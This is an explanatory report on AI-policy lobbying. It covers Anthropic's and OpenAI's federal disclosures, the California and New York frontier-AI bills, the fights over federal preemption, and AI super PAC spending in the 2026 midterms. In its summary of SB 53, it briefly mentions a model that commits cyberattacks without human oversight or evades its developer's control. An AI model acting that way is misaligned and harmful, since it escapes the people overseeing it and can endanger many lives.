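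Information about Anthropic's outside lobbying firms doesn't show how much of their work concerns catastrophic risk. Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC* covers four reports by one of them, Aquia Group, totaling $240,000, and describes work on AI infrastructure, export controls, procurement standards and a bill called the GAIN AI Act. In December 2025 Anthropic also hired Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, one of the firms that lobby for Americans for Responsible Innovation, but sharing a lobbying firm is weak evidence of a shared agenda, as Holland & Knight's mix of clients shows.

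### OpenAI's five issues

OpenAI writes much less on the form. Its report for the fourth quarter of 2025, also published by the U.S. Senate, lists five issues for $890,000 of lobbying: artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright, and privacy. It names no bill and has no entry for safety standards, export controls, procurement, health care or antitrust. Energy could be covered only under "infrastructure".

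OpenAI's list of five issues seems incomplete. Its lobbyists contacted the Department of Labor, presumably about AI and jobs, but none of the issues refers to work. They could likewise have discussed catastrophic risk and reported it only as "artificial intelligence".

If that entry counts as possible catastrophic-risk lobbying, an even split assigns it a fifth of the total, or $178,000. Adding cybersecurity doubles the figure to $356,000, and the highest possible figure is again the whole total. This method favors vague entries, since OpenAI's single unspecific entry produces a larger share than Anthropic's three entries that at least mention regulation or safeguards.

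OpenAI's list had hardly changed by 2026. Its first-quarter report covered the same five subjects, according to the Revolving Door Project. For the second quarter, Axios listed copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. Axios also concluded that all the major AI companies were following government safety standards closely. That may be true of OpenAI, although the issues it disclosed do not include those standards.

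Some of OpenAI's earlier lobbying left a clearer record. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* covers lobbying for the company by Tony Samp, the former director of the Senate AI Caucus. The bills listed include the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, and a bill on deceptive AI in elections. The record doesn't show which of these bills OpenAI supported.

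OpenAI's position on pre-release testing is better documented. The Revolving Door Project reports that the company backed an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and worked on it with the White House. Under the order, developers can give the government a new model up to 30 days before release so that officials can evaluate its cybersecurity risks. Most people would consider a model that could help attackers shut down a power grid a catastrophic risk, so this lobbying is relevant, although the evaluation is voluntary.

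### Adding the developers to the outer count

The catastrophic-risk groups spent an estimated $600,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic lists standards among its lobbying issues, so the broadest count adds all $1.97 million of its lobbying spending, for a total of about $2.6 million. The same method gives about $4.7 million for the first half of the year, three-quarters of it from Anthropic. Including any other developer whose reports mention safety standards would raise these figures.

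The outer count excludes OpenAI because its known reports don't list safety standards. If OpenAI had added that phrase to its second-quarter report, the outer count for the quarter would have risen to almost $3.8 million, even with no change in what its lobbyists did.

Dividing each company's spending into equal shares gives a much lower result. Adding $236,000 for Anthropic brings the quarterly total to about $840,000, and adding a fifth of OpenAI's $1.2 million brings it to just under $1.1 million. Neither total is a good estimate of what the companies spent lobbying on catastrophic risk.

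If Anthropic's 2025 reports also listed standards, adding its $3.13 million to the groups' $2.3 million would bring that year's total to about $5.4 million. Legis1 describes Anthropic's third-quarter report as covering broad AI policy, with export controls among the main subjects.

### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic. Such controls normally limit what companies may sell or send abroad. Axios reported that the company's models went offline and that it rushed to negotiate. The government later lifted the controls on two advanced models, Mythos and Fable, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the mid-July article *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

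Anthropic therefore had a pressing commercial reason to talk to officials about safeguards, because talks about preventing misuse of Mythos would also have been about getting it back on sale. The company could have been both sincere about the danger and desperate to recover the revenue, and its lobbyists would have said much the same things whichever motive was stronger.

At about the same time, Anthropic reported contacting more of the government. It listed only Congress and the White House in the first quarter, and added the Commerce and Treasury departments in the second. The form doesn't give dates, so the new contacts could have taken place before June, but negotiations over the controls are an obvious explanation for the contacts with Commerce.

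The controls on Anthropic cannot explain all of its interest in export controls, because it had already listed that subject in the first quarter, together with distillation and the AI OVERWATCH Act. Those entries concern who may buy advanced chips and who may copy American models. In the second-quarter report, "Export Controls and Distillation" could cover lobbying to tighten controls on others, to escape controls on Anthropic, or both.

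A dispute with the Pentagon causes the same difficulty. In the first quarter Anthropic was fighting the department over which uses of its models the company would allow in classified work, and Trump administration officials accused Anthropic of being "woke", as Axios reported. The entry "Artificial Intelligence Procurement, DOW Procurement, Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy" covers that dispute. (DOW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon.) Limits on military use may be a safety measure, but the dispute also affected Anthropic's access to a very large customer.

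### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The lobbying reports never show what a company asks for, so the draft is unusually direct evidence of what Anthropic wanted.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic's leaked bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would override some state laws.

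Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The court test seems to be its most serious limitation. Evidence that a model might help someone build a weapon is usually uncertain until somebody tries, so a government that has to prove imminent danger could easily lose the case or bring it too late. A defender of the draft could answer that officials with more discretion might block models for political reasons. Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved, because its own models had just gone offline under a government order.

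On the state laws, Anthropic said that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Sharing a draft bill with congressional staff is ordinary lobbying, and Anthropic would have to report it. The entry could be as general as "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which Anthropic used in its reports for the first two quarters of 2026. Fourth-quarter reports are not due until January 2027.

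### Whether talk of extinction is a corporate strategy

Critics offer two commercial reasons for AI companies to talk about extinction. Warning that a product might destroy humanity implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which could impress customers and investors. The warnings may also persuade lawmakers to adopt rules that are too expensive for a rich developer's smaller competitors to follow.

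Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers see Anthropic's safety campaign as a disguised power grab meant to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, had made a similar accusation in October 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a blog post about the company's cooperation with the administration.

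The lobbying reports can't show whether the claim about inflating products is true, because a company that wanted to impress investors would talk about superintelligence in interviews and advertisements, which the reports mostly leave out. Both companies did have investors to impress, and Stan describes them as heading for stock-market listings and wanting a friendly reception in Washington. But that gives them a reason to lobby on almost anything, including copyright and energy, and a warning about extinction could just as easily frighten investors away.

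The reports provide more evidence about the critics' claim that Anthropic wants rules it can bear, and that evidence is consistent with the claim. The largest group of Anthropic's entries is on export controls, chips and distillation. Tighter rules in these areas would mostly burden foreign competitors and the companies that sell them chips, while Anthropic would give up little.

Anthropic's lobbying on export-control bills is consistent with self-interest but does not prove it, because the AI Policy Network, which has no models to sell, also lobbied on them.

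Defenders of the companies reply that some of them also support rules that would bind themselves. Anthropic's draft bill, which critics considered weak, would let the government block Anthropic's own models. The company has also given $40 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, though that is election money and not part of its lobbying total. A firm that wanted only to avoid regulation would have no obvious reason to do either.

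The defenders also point out that most of the industry resists such rules. *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, a PYMNTS article that draws on the Financial Times, quotes Amba Kak as saying that the companies' lobbying had been "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support. Kak helps lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. If warnings of extinction reliably won profitable regulation, more of the big spenders should be using them. Meta spent three times as much as Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, and Axios did not list catastrophic risk among Meta's main lobbying subjects.

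Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Not all of Anthropic's money is on that side, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight.

Kak's criticism, which is about preventing regulation, and Lewis's, which is about using it, can both apply to a company that supports a modest federal law to replace stricter state ones. Anthropic's draft fits that description in part, depending on how the company rewrites the section on state laws. OpenAI's support for voluntary testing fits Kak's criticism better, because a voluntary scheme does little to hinder competitors and makes a binding one look less urgent.

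There is therefore a fairly strong case that these companies try to steer regulation towards rules they can accept, as hospitals, insurers and drone makers do. The case that their warnings are insincere is much weaker, because people who believe a technology is dangerous can still prefer rules that let their own company stay in business.

The dispute with the Pentagon counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour. The company kept to its limits on military use at the risk of losing government business, which is hard to explain as a way to sell more AI. However, Anthropic set those limits itself and could change them without asking Congress.

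Gold reported that by the third quarter of 2026, AI companies were also talking about antitrust in Washington, a subject that appears in neither Anthropic's second-quarter report nor OpenAI's from the end of 2025. Antitrust law can matter for safety, because competitors who agree to delay a dangerous model may be breaking it, but it also matters to any large company that fears an investigation. An entry reading "antitrust" would not show whether a company had asked for permission to slow down together with its competitors or for regulators to leave it alone.

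## State AI safety bills and the attempt to override them

Federal lobbying reports seldom show whether a line about AI refers to catastrophic risk or to cloud contracts. Lobbying on catastrophic risk is much easier to identify in a few state bills, mainly California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risk, and companies and safety groups took public positions on them. While the states debated them, the White House and much of the technology industry tried to get the federal government to override state AI laws altogether.

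### SB 1047 and its opponents

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to a later summary by the California Legislature, a developer would have needed a safety plan before training, and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the model's risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to an outside audit. The bill would have barred developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers.

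In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that propose it and help write it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed three for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported SB 1047, credited the sponsors with much of the bill's detail and backing.

More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed California's AI regulation bill, over three times as many as supported it, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Google, OpenAI and Meta all spoke against the bill while saying they favoured reasonable regulation. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that every major AI company was either lobbying against it or belonged to a trade group that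 was, though it noted that membership doesn't prove a company agreed with its trade group.

CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected to the liability developers would face, the bill's effect on open-source software, and the full shutdown requirement, which it considered unworkable. The Chamber of Progress called the bill "based on science fiction fantasies".

Much of the campaign took place in public. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. Y Combinator, which funds startups, organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener called this "categorically false". Lovely reported in *Lies and deception* that Andreessen Horowitz also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

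### What California's records show

Organisations that hire lobbyists in California report their spending to the secretary of state every quarter, and the state puts the reports online (CalMatters 2025). These reports are better than the federal ones because filers list bills by number and give exact sums instead of rounding to the nearest $10,000.

But filers report one total for all their lobbying. California Target Book's *SB 892* collects the filings that mention SB 892, a bill on state purchases of automated decision systems, and many of those filings also name SB 1047. The table shows what four clients paid outside firms in the third quarter of 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047 and sent it to Newsom.

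| Client | Fee | Bills listed | Equal share for SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, an education company | $42,000 | 10 | $4,200 |
| Amazon | $34,500 | 6 | $5,750 |
| IBM | $28,000 | 3 | About $9,300 |
| California Chamber of Commerce | $15,000 | 5 | $3,000 |

If the four clients' $119,500 is split evenly among the bills they listed, about $22,000 goes to SB 1047. That figure is as arbitrary as the even splits of federal reports. Amazon had paid its firm the same $34,500 in the second quarter for a partly different list of six bills, so the payment looks like another flat retainer.

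IBM's filing comes closest to linking spending to SB 1047. Its lobbying firm listed three bills under the legislature but only SB 1047 under the governor's office, so any lobbying of the governor's office that quarter was presumably about that bill. It is unknown how much of the $28,000 went to that lobbying.

Lobbying reports can also list bills that are no longer under consideration. TechEquity Collaborative, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, listed SB 1047 in its report for the first three months of 2025, months after the veto. It seems to have copied its list from the previous summer.

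Google's total spending on California lobbying in 2024 overstates what it spent against SB 1047. Route Fifty (2026) described the roughly $10 million Google spent that year as money to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism. But most of the $10.7 million that Google reported for the third quarter went to two groups that ran advertisements against bills that would have made technology platforms pay for news. Google paid $7 million to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association (CalMatters, 2024).

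That leaves about $950,000 for more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several state agencies. If Google had split that equally among the bills, it would have spent roughly $30,000 on SB 1047, though it clearly cared more about that bill than about most of the others.

CCIA's report for the quarter lists SB 1047 among 25 bills. Someone who searched for the bill's number and added up the totals could therefore attribute the $7 million to the fight over AI safety and count it twice, once from Google's report and once from CCIA's. The totals include the advertising because California's reports cover it, unlike federal reports under Method A.

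Wiener told CalMatters that Google's lobbying in the Capitol on SB 1047 "was not a tidal wave of activity" and that its efforts were mostly "online and on social media". This is fairly strong evidence that Google's Capitol lobbying was limited, since Wiener had an incentive to portray the opposition as overwhelming. Amazon spent more than $918,000 that quarter and Meta nearly $366,000, but those sums cover all their California lobbying, not just SB 1047.

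Some of the AI developers' influence cost very little. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024, according to KQED, and reported spending nearly $140,000 on lobbying that year. Anthropic reported no California lobbying expenses until 2025, but in 2024, after Wiener changed the bill in response to industry comments, it wrote to Newsom that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs". The letter was probably among the more useful endorsements the bill received.

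The sponsors' spending is harder to find. None of the three appears in the second- or third-quarter filings that mention SB 892, perhaps because they had no interest in that bill. The Action Fund's total expenses for 2024 were $2.39 million, so it spent at most that much on SB 1047, and surely much less. The records are not enough to calculate a ratio between the two sides' spending on the bill.

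### The veto

Amendments weakened the bill before it reached Newsom. They dropped a proposed new agency and limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Eleveld, co-founder of a non-profit that promotes AI safeguards, argued that the technology lobby had "severely weakened" the bill without fully defeating it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development. In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He then convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating the most advanced models.

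The opponents got the veto they wanted, but it is hard to say how much their lobbying contributed to it. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress had predicted the veto on the grounds that Newsom regarded technology as "a crown jewel of California's economy". A governor with that view might well have vetoed the bill without being lobbied. Transformer reported polls in which 77 percent of Californians supported the bill, so Newsom was not simply following public opinion. The opponents also had the easier task at that stage, since they only had to persuade one person.

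### SB 53: disclosure instead of restrictions

Wiener's next bill followed the expert group's report of June 2025. Newsom signed it later that year, making California the first state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* had anticipated. The table compares the two bills.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that cost more than $100 million to train | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
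| Safety plan | Adopt one before training | Publish one and follow it |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |

SB 53 also addresses catastrophic risk but drops most of the earlier bill's restrictions. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

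SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects employees who report such dangers. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that most of the companies already published safety plans like those the law requires, though inconsistently. The law makes them do so consistently and follow their own policies.

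The evidence that lobbying had an effect is stronger for this bill than for the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that lawmakers had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and it listed the changes. Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let developers keep risk assessments of internally used models from the public and give the state only confidential summaries.

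A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company above the revenue threshold.

Another concession was a small preemption clause of California's own. The text published by the California Legislature overrides any city or county rule, adopted in 2025 or later, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Action Fund as a sponsor. Unions, civil society groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet, another trade association, said they would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it. The committee cautioned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

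The recorded sums again cover lobbying on many bills. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each spent nearly $200,000 in the first half of 2025. For all of 2025, Route Fifty reported that Google spent more than $3.5 million, Anthropic more than $200,000 and OpenAI more than $155,000.

Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying state officials in 2025, according to Pasadena Now. The paper's larger figure of nearly $30 million includes $20 million in election money for a political committee that backs candidates opposed to AI regulation.

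Anthropic, the only big developer that supported SB 53, spent slightly more on lobbying in Sacramento than OpenAI and a small fraction of what Google or Meta spent. That was less than a tenth of what it spent on federal lobbying that year, although California was about to regulate it.

### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, the act requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the bill, and an industry-backed super PAC later campaigned against Bores.

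The biggest changes came after the vote. A New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that lawmakers agree to pass once the governor has signed a bill. In December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Talks seemed to reach a stalemate before legislative leaders got some of the bill restored, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

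Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that the amended version closely resembles California's law but differs in a few important ways.

The negotiated fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, so the higher fine for repeat offenders seems to be one of the points lawmakers won.

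Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Their lobbying may explain why Governor Hochul rewrote the act, but she has rewritten many bills. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reported that she had used chapter amendments on about one bill in seven, more than any predecessor.

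On the other side, more than 150 New York parents signed a letter to Hochul that The Tech Oversight Project (2025) organised with the group ParentsTogether. The letter referred to the stakes for "kids, parents, and families", even though the bill was about catastrophic risk from frontier models.

The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the final version because it reduced the "patchwork" of differing state laws. This helped developers, but it also weakened their case for preemption, at least on catastrophic risk, because two of the largest states now had much the same law.

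### Two defeats in Congress and an executive order

The first serious attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws, which Senator Ted Cruz tried to attach to the 2025 budget bill. Most of the Senate's 47 Democrats opposed it, so its opponents needed only a few of the 53 Republicans. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Josh Hawley had vowed to remove it and that Rand Paul would support an amendment. John Cornyn worried about its effect on a new Texas AI law.

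The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The idea had more support than the vote suggests, because nearly every senator who had backed it must have voted to remove it, presumably once it had clearly lost.

Cruz promised in September to revive the moratorium, according to Biometric Update. In November House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill, and President Trump backed the idea the next day (Alvarez, 2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also backed a moratorium. S&P Global (2025) reported CCIA's estimate that a ten-year moratorium would save the federal government $600 billion. CCIA is a trade association whose members wanted the moratorium.

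On December 2 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) described this as an apparent failure for a powerful coalition of technology companies, backed by the White House's AI chief. It was the second major defeat of the year, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

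Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

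The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, which mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. But he had signed the original reluctantly in 2024, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change he already wanted.

### Who stopped preemption, and with what money

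Americans for Responsible Innovation, the biggest spender in the broad count of catastrophic-risk lobbying, celebrated the removal of preemption from the defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported that the group credited a coalition of "state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions, whistleblowers, and other public advocates". The group had an interest in making the movement sound large, but other evidence supports its description.

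Many of the most prominent opponents of the moratorium relied mainly on arguments that do not depend on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called preemption "a subsidy to Big Tech", according to StateScoop. In the conservative Daily Signal, Adams (2025) warned that it could make many state laws protecting children moot. Cornyn was concerned about a Texas statute, and EPIC about privacy and the limits of presidential power.

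The industry's spending was large but covered much more than preemption. Bloomberg Government counted a record $37.2 million in AI-related lobbying fees for the last quarter of 2025, when the fight over the defence bill took place, but that total includes work for some opponents of preemption. Meta alone spent $13.8 million on federal lobbying across all subjects in the first half of that year, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*.

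The catastrophic-risk groups spent far less, an estimated $2.3 million in all of 2025, but they were only a small part of the opposition.

Unions also have large lobbying budgets. In California alone, the Service Employees International Union reported spending nearly $3.4 million on lobbying in 2024, though it took positions on hundreds of bills. Governors and state legislators needed no lobbying budget, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts public officials acting in their official capacity, so a governor's call to a senator doesn't appear in lobbying reports, even if it is influential.

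No one can therefore calculate what the campaign against preemption cost. Hawley, DeSantis and the parents' groups would have had their own reasons to object even without the catastrophic-risk groups, so it would be wrong to conclude that the latter's few million dollars beat the whole industry. The catastrophic-risk groups could add organisation and a public argument, but the spending figures don't show whether that changed a vote.

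Defeating SB 1047 was also much easier than passing preemption, and money may well be more effective at blocking laws than at passing them. Opponents of SB 1047 needed only Newsom's veto. To pass preemption, the industry needed majorities in both chambers of Congress and a bill to attach it to, and in 2025 a small group of Republicans was enough to threaten its passage in the Senate.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act fit this explanation less well, because they passed despite opposition from much of the industry. But their supporters had to accept smaller fines and, in California, give up outside audits. In the states, the industry succeeded most reliably at changing the content of bills, which would not show up in a count of wins and losses.

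### The federal proposals of 2026

In 2025, supporters of preemption proposed that Congress pause state AI laws without setting comparable federal safety rules. During 2026, the leading House proposals began to include such rules.

The White House framework of March 20 was still close to the old approach and sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Proskauer, the administration wanted Congress to enact it by the end of the year. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no such authority.

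Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed the bigger change. Their draft Great American AI Act, released on June 4, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would have required the largest developers to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft was stricter on audits than SB 53.

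Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that she joined because of the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks. If so, news about a model's abilities made the bargain possible.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Meanwhile, states continued to legislate, and Illinois had just passed its own bill on frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

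In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the parts on advanced models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, Anthropic's leaked draft added another proposal to override some state laws.

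The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect protections for minors, laws that apply to everyone, rules for businesses that use AI, or the states' own purchasing.

These exceptions address many of the objections that defeated preemption in 2025. Parents would keep state child-safety laws, and unions could still seek state rules on how employers use AI. The bill would bar states from regulating almost exactly the areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. Whether those two laws would survive might depend on how courts interpret "new". The wider coalition would have less reason to fight such a bill. The catastrophic-risk groups could be left defending the state laws with far fewer allies,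 or they could decide that a federal audit requirement is worth more to them than those laws.

Trahan has since moved closer to the states' position. A summary of the bill that Trahan published on November 19 calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave "more protective" ones in force. As Broadband Breakfast points out, someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. That could be difficult if, for example, the federal law required audits that California does not, while California required faster reports of dangerous incidents. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so Trahan's version has a better chance there than it would have had in 2026.

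## The 2026 midterm elections: money for and against AI regulation

Democrats won the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, and will control the House in January. AI-focused super PACs spent more than $72 million on those elections. In the federal elections, committees that favoured AI regulation outspent the industry's committees by about 60 percent. In lobbying, by contrast, catastrophic-risk groups spend a small fraction of what technology companies spend.

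### How election money differs from lobbying money

Lobbyists try to persuade people who already hold office, while super PACs try to change who holds it, mostly by paying for advertisements. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), companies and very rich people have been a major and growing source of election money since the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC* in 2010. Companies still cannot legally give money directly to candidates for Congress, but they can give unlimited amounts to super PACs.

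Election filings are also more precise than federal lobbying reports ever are. A super PAC has to name its donors and report what it spends for or against each candidate. Transformer's tracker of these filings shows that a committee called Think Big spent $256,692 on March 16, 2026, to oppose Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. But the filing doesn't include Think Big's reason for opposing Bores, so the issue behind the money has to be inferred.

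Some donors also stay hidden. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) explains that a non-profit registered as a "social welfare" organisation does not have to disclose its donors. It can pass money to a super PAC, which then names only the non-profit.

### Leading the Future and the crypto model

The industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to Stan (2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million, according to Gage (2026, *The AI factions*). Other early supporters included the AI company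 Perplexity and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway (Fortune, 2025).

Leading the Future passes most of its money to affiliates. It gave $20 million to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which backs Republicans. Adding up the three committees' income would therefore count $40 million twice. A third affiliate, Building the Future, began running advertisements in favour of data centres in mid-October. Build American AI, a non-profit that doesn't disclose its donors, campaigns on issues.

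Estimates of what the network raised vary widely. In April, it announced a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Koltai puts donations from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders at $125 million. The tracker at Citation Needed, a newsletter by the technology writer Molly White, shows $80.8 million, of which $75.1 million went to Leading the Future itself.

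The lowest figure fits the accounts best. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November, and that the whole network had a little over $20 million in cash in mid-October. If Leading the Future had received $125 million, it should have had about $70 million left. The $140 million figure may include pledges, or gifts to Build American AI.

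The model for this spending was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes its method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who favour strict regulation, and giving money to allies and possible allies in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake quickly claimed credit. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of it. Such fear can let a super PAC influence members without spending money against them.

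### Public First and the newer committees

The Public First network launched a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a social welfare non-profit that funds three super PACs. By early November it had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans, and $1 million to Public First PAC, which works with both parties. Public First PAC had passed nearly all its money on to the other two.

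Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026. According to WYSU (2026), the company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy, and that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations opposed to regulation. It later gave another $20 million. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections, so the $40 million does not belong in a total of the super PACs' spending.

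The restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because a gift that covers Public First Action's other work leaves more of the other donors' money for elections. The non-profit said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Even if that total included all $40 million from Anthropic, about $40 million would have come from others, more than enough for the $24.3 million the non-profit gave to its super PACs. The public cannot see who most of those donors were. One known donor to the super PACs is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million of his own money.

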